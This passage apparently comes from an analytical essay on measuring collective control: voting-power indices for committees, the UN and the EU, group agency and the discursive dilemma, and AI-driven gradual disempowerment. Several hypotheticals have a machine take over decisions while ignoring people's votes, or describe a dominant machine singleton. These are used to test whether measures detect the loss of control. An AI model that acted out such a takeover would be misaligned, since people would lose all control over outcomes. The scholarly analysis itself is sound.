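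$P_i$ is the share of winning coalitions that would lose if the member switched to no, and $I_i$ is the share of losing coalitions that would win if the member switched to yes.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo decide by majority. The three pairs and the whole committee win, which is four of the eight possible coalitions, so the power to act is 4/8. Ana could make two of these four lose by leaving her pair with Ben or her pair with Cleo, so her power to prevent is 1/2. She could also make two of the four losing coalitions win by joining Ben or Cleo when either votes yes alone. The table compares majority rule with the other possible thresholds.

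| Yes votes needed | Power to act | Each member's power to prevent | Each member's power to initiate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 7/8 | 1/7 | 1 |
| Two | 4/8 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Three | 1/8 | 1 | 1/7 |

If the committee moves from majority rule to unanimity, every member gains a veto, but the committee loses three quarters of its power to act. Each member's vote also becomes less likely to decide the result. Under majority rule, Ana's vote is decisive whenever the other two disagree, which happens half the time if each votes by coin toss. Under unanimity, it is decisive only when both of them vote yes, which happens a quarter of the time.

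John Maynard Keynes made a similar point when Britain and the United States were planning the International Monetary Fund. The United States, which then had 33 per cent of the votes, wanted major decisions to need four fifths of them, which would give it a veto. *The use of Coleman's power indices to inform the choice of voting* (Leech 2002) recounts Keynes's reply that such a rule would hinder the Americans in making changes as much as it helped them block changes. The Americans got their way, and the threshold for special decisions later rose to 85 per cent. Leech finds that at this level all the power measures of the five largest members are close to zero, except for the American power to prevent action, which is total.

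Joint capacity is 1 bit under each of the committee's rules, because the three members can together produce either result. Independent capacity is also 1 bit under unanimity, because the members pass half of all proposals if each votes yes about 79 per cent of the time. Coleman's measure therefore adds information about how many of the possible combinations of votes lead to action.

The power to act is less reliable as a sign that a body has lost control. Suppose a machine takes over the committee's decision while Ana, Ben and Cleo go on voting. If the machine rejects everything, no coalition wins and the power to act falls from 4/8 to 0, as it should. If the machine approves everything, all eight coalitions count as winning, including the empty one, and the power to act rises to 1. So we also have to check that the result still depends on the votes. The fall can also be tiny. The council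 of ten that needs unanimity has a power to act of only 1/1,024, so a fall to 0 barely changes the figure, even though the council loses its whole bit of joint capacity.

The power to act also doesn't depend on who holds the power inside the body. Leech notes that a body with a dictator has a power to act of 1/2, the same as under majority rule. Coleman found that blocs within a body can raise or lower its power, depending on whether their internal rules are less or more restrictive than the body's own. For example, a council of nine that needs seven votes has 46 winning coalitions out of 512, which gives it a power to act of 9 per cent. If seven members agree to vote as their majority decides, the figure rises to 50 per cent. If the seven vote yes only when they all agree, it falls to 0.8 per cent. In both cases the other two members have no influence.

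### The Security Council and the General Assembly

The United Nations Security Council began with eleven members, and its decisions needed seven votes. Except on procedural matters, the seven had to include all five permanent members: China, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. The other two votes had to come from the six elected members. Those six could vote in 64 ways, 57 of which had at least two yes votes. So 57 of the 2,048 possible coalitions, or 2.8 per cent, could pass a non-procedural decision.

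Since 1965 the Council has had fifteen members and a threshold of nine. The permanent five need at least four of the ten elected members, so 848 of the 32,768 possible coalitions, or 2.6 per cent, are winning. Hosli, Moody and colleagues (2011) report the same two percentages in *Squaring the Circle*. They agree with Coleman that the original structure nearly immobilised the Council and that enlargement reduced its power further.

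But the enlargement mattered much less than the vetoes. The permanent members all vote yes in only one of the 32 combinations of their votes, so the power to act couldn't exceed 3.1 per cent however the elected members voted. Procedural questions need any nine votes and allow no veto, so 9,949 coalitions win, or 30 per cent.

Each permanent member has a power to prevent of 100 per cent, but it could turn only 848 of the 31,920 losing coalitions into winning ones by joining them, so its power to initiate is 2.7 per cent. An elected member has a power to prevent of 9.9 per cent and a power to initiate of 0.3 per cent.

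Hosli and colleagues also calculated the effects of reform plans. Two models from a United Nations panel, each with 24 members and the existing five vetoes, would give a power to act of 2.1 per cent. One proposal, to abolish the veto, would raise it above 27 per cent. The African Union's proposal for eleven vetoes would limit it to one coalition in 2,048, or 0.05 per cent. Gould and Rablen (2016) compared the fairness and efficiency of eleven reform proposals. Only two, weakening the veto and having the European Union act as a single member, did robustly better than the present arrangement on both measures.

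If all 193 member states of the United Nations had to agree, only one coalition in $2^{193}$ would win, or about one in $10^{58}$. Each state would have total power to prevent action, and the body would have practically no power to act. Under a simple majority, its power to act would be exactly one half. Hosli and Dörfler point out in *Why is change so slow* that raising the threshold lowers the chance of a winning coalition non-linearly. If each of the 193 states voted by coin toss, the power to act would be about 7.5 per cent at a threshold of 55 per cent, 0.3 per cent at 60 per cent, and less than two in a million at two thirds.

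### The Council of the European Union

The Council of the European Union, in which a minister represents each member state, has changed its voting rules often enough to allow comparisons over a long period. *From Rome to Lisbon and Beyond* (Antonakakis, Badinger and Reuter, 2014) counts the winning coalitions under the voting weights and thresholds of each period since 1958, assuming that no state abstains.

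In the first Council, France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two, and Luxembourg one. A measure needed 12 of the 17 votes. The three large states could pass it alone, which gives eight winning coalitions, one for each combination of votes by the other three. Two large states could also pass it with both Belgium and the Netherlands. There were three possible pairs of large states, and Luxembourg's vote never changed the result, so each pair gives two winning coalitions, which adds six. That makes 14 winning coalitions out of 64, or 21.9 per cent.

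Coleman assumes that all coalitions are equally likely, but the last column of the table is based on the assumption that every *number* of yes votes, from none to all, is equally likely.

| Period or rule | Members | Power to act (%) | If every number of yes votes is equally likely (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958–1972 | 6 | 21.88 | 35.00 |
| 1973–1980 | 9 | 14.65 | 32.30 |
| 1981–1985 | 10 | 13.67 | 32.14 |
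| 1986–1994 | 12 | 9.81 | 31.03 |
| 1995–April 2004 | 15 | 7.78 | 31.03 |
| May–October 2004 | 25 | 3.49 | 30.49 |
| November 2004–2006 | 25 | 3.59 | 29.19 |
| 2007–October 2014 | 27 | 2.03 | 27.50 |
| Lisbon rule, same members | 27 | 16.62 | 37.80 |
| Lisbon rule, with Croatia | 28 | 15.73 | 36.79 |

Before the enlargements of 2004 and 2007, Hosli warned in *Power, Connected Coalitions, and Efficiency* that admitting more members would tilt the Council further towards the status quo unless it lowered its threshold. The threshold instead rose from 71 to 74 per cent of the votes, and the Council's power to act fell to about a quarter of its former value. The Lisbon Treaty replaced the weighted votes with a double majority of 55 per cent of the states, representing 65 per cent of the population.

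Petróczy and Csató (2023), in *Voting power in the Council of the European Union*, put the present Council's power to act at 13.2 per cent. They count 27 members, without the United Kingdom, and use different population figures, so this figure doesn't directly continue the earlier series. A Franco-German working group proposed raising the share of states required to 60 per cent and lowering the share of population required to 60 per cent. That would reduce the power to act to 8.4 per cent, because a measure would need 17 states instead of 15. If a measure needed 13 states and 57 per cent of the population, the power to act would more than double, to 30.1 per cent, while no country's share of voting power would change by more than about a twentieth. Changes in members' relative shares are therefore a poor guide to changes in a body's power to act.

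### Whether every coalition is equally likely

Hosli and colleagues acknowledge that "no" votes are rare in the Security Council, partly because members bargain beforehand and usually don't call a vote they expect to fail. Modelling each vote as a coin toss therefore overstates how often members vote no. If each member independently voted yes 90 per cent of the time, 59 per cent of proposals would pass, both before and after the enlargement.

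Leech replies that equal likelihood reflects each member's right to vote either way, and so shows the effect of the rules themselves, but isn't meant to describe behaviour. Coleman likewise thought his analysis could help predict behaviour but couldn't do so by itself.

This answers the complaint about realism, but other assumptions use just as little information about how members will vote. One is that proposals differ in their general appeal, so for each proposal we draw a probability at random between 0 and 1, and every member votes yes with that probability. This assumption makes every number of yes votes equally likely, as in the last column of the table, and underlies the voting power index that Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik introduced in 1954. Petróczy and Csató prefer it for the European Union, because a proposal that appeals to some governments is more likely to appeal to others.

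The choice between these assumptions can change the result greatly. Unanimity among 193 states has a probability of one in $10^{58}$ if all coalitions are equally likely, and one in 194 if all numbers of yes votes are. Under the second assumption, the Security Council's power to act is 16.54 per cent before the enlargement and 16.49 per cent after it, so the further loss that Coleman noticed almost disappears. In the European table, the November 2004 rule change slightly raised the power to act under one assumption and lowered it under the other.

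If every coalition that wins under a new rule would also have won under the old one, the new rule can't make action more likely, whatever probabilities we attach to the coalitions. This applies, for example, when the committee of three moves from majority to unanimity. It doesn't apply to admitting new members, because that changes the list of coalitions.

Members' votes may also be correlated. Hosli and colleagues estimated how far the Security Council's five permanent members had voted alike in the General Assembly between 1946 and 2002, and used those correlations to recalculate the Council's power to act. The result hardly changed. The United States, the United Kingdom and France tended to vote together and against Russia and China, so the effects roughly cancelled out. But Hosli and colleagues kept each member's chance of voting yes at one half, the assumption that matters most here.

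### Passing a measure and carrying it out

A body can pass a measure that nobody carries out, and some measures also need the consent of other institutions. Most European Union laws, for example, need the approval of the European Parliament as well as the Council, as Antonakakis and colleagues point out. If we treat the Parliament as equally likely to approve or reject, independently of the Council, the chance that both approve is half the Council's 15.73 per cent, or just under 8 per cent. We can add other institutions whose consent is necessary in the same way, because each is in effect another member with a veto.

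This repair is harder to make when the obstacle has no voting rule. If a machine took over the civil service and ignored every law passed by a parliament that decides by majority, the parliament's power to act would still be one half, because the measure covers only the step from votes to a formal decision.

### Blocking as a form of control

Members sometimes care more about being able to block decisions than about the body's power to act. Under the Luxembourg Compromise of 1966, the European Commission would postpone a decision if a member state felt very important interests were at risk. Antonakakis and colleagues leave this informal agreement out of their figures because most lawyers regard it as a political declaration. On its most extreme reading, it gave each of the six states a veto, which would have cut the Council's power to act from 14/64 to 1/64.

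Coleman never claimed that a body should have as much power to act as possible. Petróczy and Csató don't claim this either, and they suggest that decisions might be less stable when more coalitions can win. What Coleman calls the power to prevent covers blocking, but it belongs to individual members, so we still need to know what blocking is worth to the body as a whole.

One of Coleman's examples, as Leech describes it, concerns farmers who share a stream that any one of them can pollute. With five farmers, the group's power to act in the same situation is 31/32 if the action is polluting the stream and 1/32 if the action is keeping it clean. Coleman thought the difficulty of restraining such nuisances reflects the group's lower power to act.

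Measuring control in bits avoids the choice of label. If the farmers vote by tossing coins, their votes determine about 0.2 bits of the stream's state under either description. A majority vote would give them 1 bit. By this measure, control is greatest when the power to act is one half, and the Security Council's enlargement reduced its control from 0.18 to 0.17 bits. These figures still depend on the assumption that members vote by coin toss.

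### The choice of agenda

The calculation begins when a proposal reaches the vote, but in practice much of the influence comes earlier. In 2004 France drafted a Security Council resolution on children in armed conflict, using a list of affected places that included Chechnya and Northern Ireland. Russia and the United Kingdom objected in private. Hosli and colleagues report that the wording then changed from "armed conflicts" to "situations of concern", and the Council adopted the resolution unanimously, so a record of the votes would not show either objection.

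The formal rules still mattered here, because a private threat from a permanent member carries weight only if that member can veto the resolution in public. An agenda-setter outside the body has influence that doesn't come from a vote in it. The Council of the European Union, for example, usually votes on proposals from the Commission, and Petróczy and Csató cite a model by Kleinowski that excludes some coalitions to account for the Commission's role. Such a model needs assumptions about what the Commission will propose, so its results don't follow from the voting rules alone. Without such assumptions, the power to act of the committee of Ana, Ben and Cleo would still be 4/8 even if a machine chose every proposal they voted on.

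## Whether humanity is a group agent

Coleman's calculation needs a list of members and a rule for combining their votes. Some philosophers think that any measure of collective power needs at least this much, because only agents have power and a group becomes an agent only by organising itself. On this view, a parliament has power of its own, while a crowd only contains people who each have some. Hindriks applies the same idea to freedom when he objects to Cohen's locked room that only a collective able to make decisions can be free or unfree. If this view is right, anyone who wants to measure humanity's power must first identify an agent that has it.

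### What makes a group an agent

List and Pettit (2011), in *Group agency*, argue that some groups really are agents, over and above the people who compose them. They apply the same test to every kind of agent. According to Raimo Tuomela's review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, an agent has states that depict how things are, states that specify how it requires things to be, and the capacity to process both and intervene when the world doesn't match its aims.

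This standard is easy to meet. As List points out in *Group Responsibility* (2019), a thermostat does so because it registers the temperature, has a target and turns on the heating when the temperature falls below the target. A company meets the standard in a more sophisticated way, with accounts that track its finances, a business plan that sets its goals and staff who carry out the plan.

The philosopher Anthony Quinton thought that talk of groups having attitudes was plainly a metaphor. On his view, saying that the industrial working class is determined to resist a law only means that most industrial workers are. List grants that a class may be too amorphous to be an agent, but he thinks firms and states are different, because social scientists can't explain what they do without treating them as agents. Economists explain a firm's behaviour by its expected profits, and game theorists modelled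 the Cold War as a contest between two players with aims and beliefs. List argues that if a science needs a property to explain things, we have good reason, though not conclusive reason, to think the property is real, just as we do with physical forces. His argument depends on the quality of these explanations, which he admits are somewhat simplistic.

Three other kinds of group are not agents in his sense, though their individual members are. The people in a stampede are a mere collection, with no aim in common. Friends who carry a sofa downstairs act jointly, because they share a plan. People who all contribute to a public good despite the temptation to free-ride act collectively, with or without a shared plan.

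It can be impossible to tell by watching a group whether its members are acting together. O'Madagain (2012), in *Group Agents*, recalls John Searle's example of people in a park who run for shelter from the rain and a dance troupe that makes exactly the same movements as part of a performance. Measuring joint capacity would not necessarily distinguish the two either, because a group can have joint capacity without being a group agent.

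### Three judges

A group agent needs beliefs and aims that fit together, and deriving them from its members is harder than it looks. In an example that originated with the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager, three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract ($p$) and the defendant's behaviour breached it ($q$).

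| | Valid contract ($p$) | Breach ($q$) | Liable ($p$ and $q$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority holds that there was a valid contract, that the defendant breached it, and that the defendant isn't liable. This discursive dilemma arises because the majority that finds a valid contract and the majority that finds a breach are made up of different judges, with only one judge in both.

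A majority of a group can accept each premise of an argument whose conclusion every member rejects. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, imagine three workers who own their company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree that they should do so only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and the loss of pay is bearable. If each worker doubts a different one of these points, each point has majority support, but all three workers oppose the sacrifice.

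The dilemma isn't rare, at least if people's views are unrelated. Suppose each judge settles $p$ and $q$ by tossing a coin for each. Of the 64 possible combinations of views, 6 produce the dilemma, or about 9 per cent. In a very large electorate that voted this way, roughly a quarter would accept both $p$ and $q$, so "$p$ and $q$" would nearly always fail. But $p$ and $q$ would each have a majority half the time, so both would have one about a quarter of the time, and the electorate would then contradict itself.

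### The impossibility theorem

List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no alternative to majority voting can avoid the problem while meeting three conditions. Universal domain requires the rule to work for any combination of individual views, as long as each person's own views are rational. Anonymity requires it to ignore who holds which view. Systematicity requires the group's judgement on each proposition to depend only on individuals' judgements on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

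The theorem is that no rule meeting these conditions always gives the group rational judgements. "Rational" means that the group takes a position on every question (completeness), never accepts both a proposition and its negation (consistency), and accepts whatever follows from what it has already accepted (deductive closure). The theorem holds for any group of at least two members if the questions include $p$, $q$, "$p$ and $q$", and "not ($p$ and $q$)".

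Anonymity and systematicity together mean that only the number of supporters counts, so the group must treat any two propositions with equal support alike. Among the three judges, $p$, $q$, and "not both $p$ and $q$" each have two supporters, so the group must accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts them, it contradicts itself, because $p$ and $q$ imply "$p$ and $q$". If it rejects them, completeness requires it to accept "$p$ and $q$", which implies $p$, but it has rejected $p$.

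The same reasoning works for any larger odd number of judges if we add pairs in which one judge accepts both $p$ and $q$ and the other rejects both. With an even number, we can choose the views so that half the judges accept "$p$ and $q$" and half don't. The group must then accept both that proposition and its negation, or neither.

Groups do reach coherent decisions, so in practice they must give something up. List and Pettit go through the options.

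One option is to give up universal domain by having the members talk until their views converge. It is enough that they can be ordered from left to right so that, on every proposition, those who say yes are all on one side of those who say no. If the number of members is odd, the majority's views are then those of the person in the middle. The three judges nearly meet this condition. In the order 1, 3, 2, they line up on the contract and on the breach, but on liability judge 3, in the middle, disagrees with both of the others.

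A group can also avoid contradictory views by giving up anonymity and letting one person's views count as the group's, either always or only when a contradiction appears. Company directors often have this authority implicitly.

Groups can also leave some questions open by requiring more than a majority. A group that faces $k$ linked questions avoids contradictions if it accepts only answers that more than $(k-1)/k$ of its members support. With three questions the threshold is two thirds, so the three judges would have to be unanimous, and in the case above they would decide nothing. If the 193 member states of the United Nations faced a hundred linked questions, at least 192 of them would have to agree on each answer.

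The last workable option is to give up systematicity. The judges could vote only on the premises, $p$ and $q$, and derive the verdict from them. The defendant is then liable, although most judges think otherwise. Tuomela reports that the 2011 book also favours relaxing systematicity. List and Pettit also consider letting the group contradict itself or ignore what its views imply, but they doubt that such a group could use its judgements to guide action.

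When a group votes on the premises and derives the conclusion from them, whoever chooses which propositions count as premises has power over the result. Suppose the court takes questions in sequence, and each answer binds the later ones. If it votes on the contract and then the breach, the defendant is liable. If it votes on the contract and then liability, it finds a valid contract and no liability, so it must conclude that there was no breach. If it votes on the breach and then liability, it must conclude that there was no valid contract. The judges' votes are the same in each case, so someone who controls only the order can choose among three complete sets of findings, which is $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits of control.

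O'Madagain doubts that a group can solve this by agreeing on a principle for ordering questions. The group would have to argue for the principle, and it would have to consider the premises of that argument in some order too. He concedes that a person's chain of reasons also ends somewhere, so a group may be no worse off than an individual here. But an individual who stops reasoning at an arbitrary point doesn't thereby give someone else control over the conclusion.

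### Who settles a group's aims

Tuomela notes that the theorem covers aims as well as judgements. This affects any measure of how well a group can attain its goals, such as the one Heitzig and Potham mention in their footnote. List and Pettit describe a party that promises in January to cut taxes and in June to raise defence spending, and must decide in September whether to cut spending on everything else. Suppose the budget must balance, so the party can't do the first two without the September cuts. If every other combination of the three decisions is possible, the party can bring about seven of the eight combinations, or about 2.8 bits.

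Suppose a third of the members want all three measures, a third want only the tax cut, and a third want only the extra defence spending. Every member's plan is affordable. Majorities support the tax cut and the defence spending and oppose the other cuts, which is the one combination the party can't bring about. If the party's goal is the majority's position on each issue, its chance of attaining that goal is 0, but if the party decides on taxes and defence first and accepts the other cuts they require, it is certain to attain its goal. The members, their wishes and their options are the same in both cases. A measure that uses collective goals therefore needs a rule for who settles them and how. Joint capacity is 2.8 bits in both cases, but it doesn't show whether the party could ever settle on one of the seven possible combinations.

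### Power over the world and control over the group

A group agent's power over the world differs from its members' control over it. Suppose that a state can bring about any of eight outcomes and that its citizens elect one of four parties, each with a fixed programme. The state has 3 bits of power and the citizens have at most 2. Later, new machinery lets the state bring about any of 1,024 outcomes, but only two parties remain. The state now has 10 bits and the citizens have at most 1.

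More generally, if citizens can affect an outcome only through the state, their control over it can't exceed either their control over the state's decisions or the state's control over the outcome. In this example, a monitor who treated the state as the agent and measured only its power would report a large gain for the people, even though their control had halved.

The 2011 book's chapter on control mainly concerns a different question. Its "control desideratum" requires a group agent to respect a sphere in which each member alone decides, and to adopt any view the member takes on a matter within it. Paskalev (2011), reviewing the book in *Leviathans Welcome!*, says this amounts to a set of inviolable human rights and finds it the least satisfying part of the book. People have applauded the idea since at least 1789, but he thinks it too often fails to give guidance in practice. He cites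 the dispute over the Danish cartoons as a case where nobody could easily say where the protected spheres lay.

In the square example, Ana's protected sphere is her lamp at home, and Ben's is his. The machine's takeover of the shared lamp affects neither sphere, so the control desideratum doesn't capture the loss. Paskalev treats members' control over what the group agent does in its own sphere as a separate issue, but that is the issue that matters for measuring collective control.

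Members can still control a group that reaches conclusions they all reject. If the three workers decide by voting on the premises, they give up their pay rise although none of them wants to. But the decision still depends entirely on their votes, and together they can produce either result, so their joint capacity over it is 1 bit whichever procedure they use. Tuomela adds that the members, or at least some individuals, choose the procedure.

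Members can also work around a procedure they dislike. Suppose judge 1 knows that the court will decide on the premises and wants the defendant to go free. Judge 1 can then vote that there was no valid contract, which leaves only judge 3 accepting the contract, so the defendant isn't liable. Judge 2 could do the same with the breach. The book asks groups to design their rules so that such strategic behaviour doesn't defeat them. Without such rules, we may learn little from the votes about what the members believe, though the members still control the outcome.

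### Whether humanity qualifies

Humanity meets the three conditions poorly. People collectively know a great deal and can act on what they know, but no procedure settles what humanity as a whole is trying to do. The United Nations has procedures, but it decides few of the things that people collectively bring about, such as the state of the climate. States and companies are group agents on List's account, but a collection of agents, like a collection of people, need not be an agent. His argument from explanation doesn't support treating humanity as an agent either. Social scientists often need to know what a government believes and wants, but it is hard to think of an event that they could explain only by what humanity believes and wants.

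In a 1970 article, Virginia Held defended a more generous view of unorganised groups, arguing that a random collection of people can sometimes be morally responsible. She thought that if the passengers in a subway carriage watch one of them attack another, and could easily stop it together, they may be responsible as a collection for failing to do what was obviously necessary. If it isn't obvious what to do, they may still be responsible for failing to organise themselves into a group that could decide.

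List sets stricter conditions than Held. He thinks a group can be responsible only if it can make moral judgements and act on them, has the information it needs, and controls its choices. He expects random collections of people to fail all three conditions, as in his example of a freak stampede in a town centre in which nobody did anything wrong. The two examples don't directly conflict, because Held's passengers can see what they should do, while List's pedestrians couldn't have foreseen the danger. A population that is slowly losing control of its institutions probably doesn't closely resemble either group. Many of its members might see that something is wrong without agreeing on a remedy, so Held's second claim, about the failure to organise, fits better than her first.

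However, her reasoning about responsibility doesn't carry over to power. In a passage that List quotes, she suggests that if a random collection of three people is responsible, then each of them is responsible. She suggests that an organised group's responsibility doesn't pass to its members in this way because the group also includes a method for making decisions. But an unorganised pair can have power that its members don't each have, as Ana and Ben's control of the shared lamp shows.

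In *Global Obligations and the Agency Objection* (2010), Bill Wringe argues that some obligations fall on everyone in the world collectively. The objection in his title is that only agents can have obligations and the world's population is not an agent. Wringe replies that an obligation can belong to all of us together but be addressed to individuals, who are clearly agents and must respond to it.

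This distinction is useful for measurement because a capacity could likewise belong to the whole population, though only individuals could exercise it. But Wringe's argument probably cannot establish such a capacity. Most people accept that nobody is obliged to do what they can't do, so a global obligation presupposes that humanity can act as required. Wringe's opponents can reply that humanity has no way of deciding, so it lacks the ability and therefore the obligation. The dispute would then depend on the disagreement between Collins and Lawford-Smith about what unorganised people are able to do. If Collins is right, researchers can measure what people could do together without first settling whether humanity is an agent.

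List also rejects the argument that groups must be responsible because otherwise nobody would be responsible for certain harms. He says it may simply be an unfortunate fact that nobody is responsible for some harms. Similarly, wanting to record a loss for humanity doesn't prove that an agent suffered it.

### A world with one decision-maker

Taken to its extreme, the requirement that humanity be an agent leads to what Nick Bostrom calls a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (2006) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency could prevent threats to its own supremacy and exert effective control over the major features of its domain. It could be a democratic world government, but also a dictatorship or a dominant machine.

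A world like this would contain an agent with enormous power, so the objection that there is nothing to measure would no longer apply. But that agent's measured power would be the same whether eight billion people chose its policies or none of them did. If the agent were a machine that ignored everyone, people would have 0 bits of control over its decisions. If only agents have power, moving from many states to a world dictatorship could count as humanity's first acquisition of power, which seems wrong. We therefore need to measure people's control over the singleton as well as the singleton's power.

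A democratic singleton would be better for its citizens, but the theorem would still apply to it. It would have to make consistent decisions on a vast number of linked questions for people who agree on very little, so it could hardly rely on convergence or near-unanimity. It would have to give someone authority over the rest or decide which questions come first, and either would give a few people a good deal of control unless the whole population settled those matters too. Because a singleton can prevent threats to its supremacy, people who lost control of it would also find it much harder to regain that control than people who can set one state against another.

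### Looking for a group agent in behaviour

Some researchers have tried to detect group agents from their behaviour alone, without examining their procedures. Maisto, Nuzzi and Pezzulo (2025), in *What the flock knows that the birds do not*, simulated 100 birds on a ten-by-ten grid. Each bird heads in one of four directions and infers its heading from its eight neighbours' headings. Over time, the birds come to face the same way.

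The researchers first looked for a Markov blanket, a statistical boundary between the inside of a system and its surroundings. The birds inside the boundary and the birds outside it carry no further information about each other once the states of the birds on the boundary are known. The researchers found such a boundary around a group of aligned birds and took this as formal evidence that the flock was an agent in its own right.

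They then added a predator that appeared briefly at a random place at step 5, before a large flock had formed, and somewhere else at step 35. Birds that sensed it scattered in random directions and passed their alarm to their neighbours. Alignment broke down faster the second time, although the rule for spreading the alarm hadn't changed.

Finally, the researchers measured how much information the birds' states carried about which quarter of the grid the predator was in. Over 1,000 simulations and all 4,950 pairs of birds, single birds' states carried no detectable information on average. Pairs of birds did carry information about the second predator's position as synergy, much as the state of the shared lamp can be learned only from Ana's and Ben's votes together. For the first predator, the average synergy was no higher than expected by chance. Birds next to each other showed synergy for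 both predators, pairs three or five cells apart only for the second, and pairs seven cells apart for neither.

Maisto and colleagues call this implicit collective knowledge. If we accept that description, it bears on only one of List and Pettit's conditions, the one about representing the world. The analysis identifies no aim belonging to the flock, and the flock broke up in response to the predator. The two signs of agency, a boundary and synergy, also need not occur together. In the study's example, the boundary was present during the first six steps, but there was no significant synergy on average when a predator arrived at step 5.

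The study also measures information that passes from the world to the birds, the opposite direction from empowerment. A flock could have a lot of this information without controlling anything. A test on pairs would also miss some of what a group does together, such as setting a lamp according to whether the number of yes votes among three voters is odd or even.

Maisto and colleagues leave open whether their methods extend to human societies, and note that people usually act together on purpose, with explicit goals. A crowd scattering from a fire might well pass the test for synergy, because the directions in which people ran would jointly indicate where the fire was, even though nobody had decided anything for the crowd. A nation would be harder to test, because its citizens also belong to companies, churches and families that cross any boundary we might draw. Even if we could draw a clear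 boundary and the citizens acted together, we still wouldn't know whether they had chosen what to do or a machine had chosen for them.

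## Whether outcomes follow what people want

A population might control an outcome without being an agent or choosing anything collectively. When more people in a city want coffee, shops sell more of it, although the city has no procedure for deciding how much coffee to drink. On this view, people control an outcome to the extent that it would have been different if they had wanted something different. This property, called responsiveness, requires only that individuals have wishes. People would lose it in the kind of gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

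### Why institutions have served people

Kulveit and colleagues use coffee to explain why systems that nobody runs for the public good often give people what they want. Farmers, drivers and baristas supply the coffee because customers can pay, and most customers can pay because somebody needs their work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of national income, and workers have received about 60 per cent of that income for over a century.

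Some of people's influence is explicit, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company. The rest is implicit, and exists because economies, states and cultures can't run without people. Kulveit and colleagues think implicit influence matters more, and that we underrate it because we have never seen it disappear. A government needs taxes, officials and soldiers. If it harms its people badly enough, it has less to tax, and its soldiers may refuse orders or let it fall. Culture has a similar limit, because an ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them.

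If AI can do the work, these limits weaken even without anyone seizing power. Companies that insist on close human oversight lose business to companies that don't, and states face the same pressure from rival states. People who expect machines to take over a skill stop learning it, which speeds up the change. Some remedies only move the problem from the economy to the state. If a state taxes AI profits and shares them out, citizens keep an income, but they now depend on a state that no longer needs their work.

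Everyone could keep the right to vote and to strike throughout this process. But a strike would achieve nothing if nobody needed the strikers' work, so a list of people's rights would not show their loss of influence.

The paper's best historical evidence comes from rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing their citizens. Their citizens tend to be less involved in politics, and the government can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. This supports the claim that dependence on citizens makes governments more responsive. But even rentier states need human soldiers and officials, so we can't infer from them what would happen if a state needed nobody.

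### Replies to the argument

Many critics accept that institutions depend on people but disagree about what would happen if that dependence ended. In the online discussion of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, one critic expected a few humans to gain power, rather than all humans to lose it. Companies run by AI would still have shareholders, and the critic couldn't see how those shareholders would lose their purchasing power. The critic asked for a simple story, plausible at every step, in which power ends up with machines whose values no human shares. One of the paper's authors replied that owners often have little control. The author's examples were a shareholder who has little idea what the companies are doing and chief executives who don't understand most of what goes on in theirs.

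In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a sceptical online response to *Gradual Disempowerment*, the author guesses that the outcomes the paper describes are ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. This raises the question of whose wishes would matter after people in general had lost influence.

The essay also questions whether handing decisions to AI is a loss, since humans are often selfish and incompetent and an aligned system could increase "our effective control of the situation". Responsiveness partly supports this argument. If a machine asked 101 people what they wanted and then did what the majority wanted, the result would depend on their wishes exactly as it does when they vote. But they might have no way to make the machine keep asking.

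Another commenter imagined that everybody had an AI assistant that followed their wishes. The assistants could warn people of a coming disaster and help them coordinate to prevent it, so perhaps disempowerment wouldn't happen. The commenter countered with a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", which holds that satisfying unwise preferences doesn't make them wiser. People also want things that conflict, such as a quiet life now and safety later, and an assistant can strengthen either wish by drawing attention to it. The assistant could then follow its user's wishes at every step and still lead to a result that the user hates. This is also a problem for responsiveness, which assumes that people have definite wishes for outcomes to follow.

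In *Why do we need social singularity*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) objects that scenarios of gradual disempowerment leave out resistance. He thinks Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes things worse and treat technology as the main cause of social change. But people respond to what they expect. A rumour that a bank will fail can make it fail, and fear of AI could similarly produce protest movements, bans or conflict well before machines replaced most workers.

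Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and coordinate, but they argue that companies would use their growing wealth to influence the state and public opinion, making coordination harder. Jedlička's objection is a good reason to doubt that events would follow a smooth path, but it doesn't help us recognise a loss if one occurred.

### Responsiveness in bits

Mutual information gives the idea a number. Let $W$ be a list of what every member of a population wants, and let $O$ be what happens. Responsiveness is then

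$$I(W;O) = H(O) - H(O|W)$$

Responsiveness is the amount by which knowing everyone's wishes would reduce our uncertainty about the outcome. Suppose each of 101 people is equally likely to want a measure to pass or fail, independently of the others, and votes accordingly. The result is equally likely to go either way, and their wishes determine it, so responsiveness is 1 bit. If a machine takes over the decision and ignores their wishes, responsiveness is 0.

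Responsiveness also detects the takeover of the bell, which joint capacity did not detect. If the machine rings the bell regardless of what Ana and Ben want, and they always follow the bell, the colour of the lamp is independent of their wishes and responsiveness is 0.

Information about people's wishes usually affects outcomes only through their joint action. When this is so, responsiveness can't exceed joint capacity. A machine that could read people's wishes directly and act on them would be an exception.

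Responsiveness depends on which wishes we consider and how likely we assume each to be. The council of ten that needs unanimity always votes no because its members always want a no. If we record only their actual wishes, nothing varies, so responsiveness is 0. If each member were equally likely to want a yes or a no, independently of the others, a proposal would pass once in 1,024 times and responsiveness would be about 0.011 bits. If some shared event, such as a flood, were equally likely to make all ten want a yes or all ten want a no, responsiveness would be 1 bit.

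### The chain of bounds for one person

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues have proved how a measure of this kind relates to empowerment and to individual power when one robot assists one person. The person pursues one of $N$ possible goals, and the robot doesn't know which. An observer who considers every goal equally likely watches the whole sequence of states, called the trajectory. *Goal revelation* is the mutual information between the goal and the trajectory, or how much the observer learns about the person's goal.

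Goal revelation lies between other quantities:

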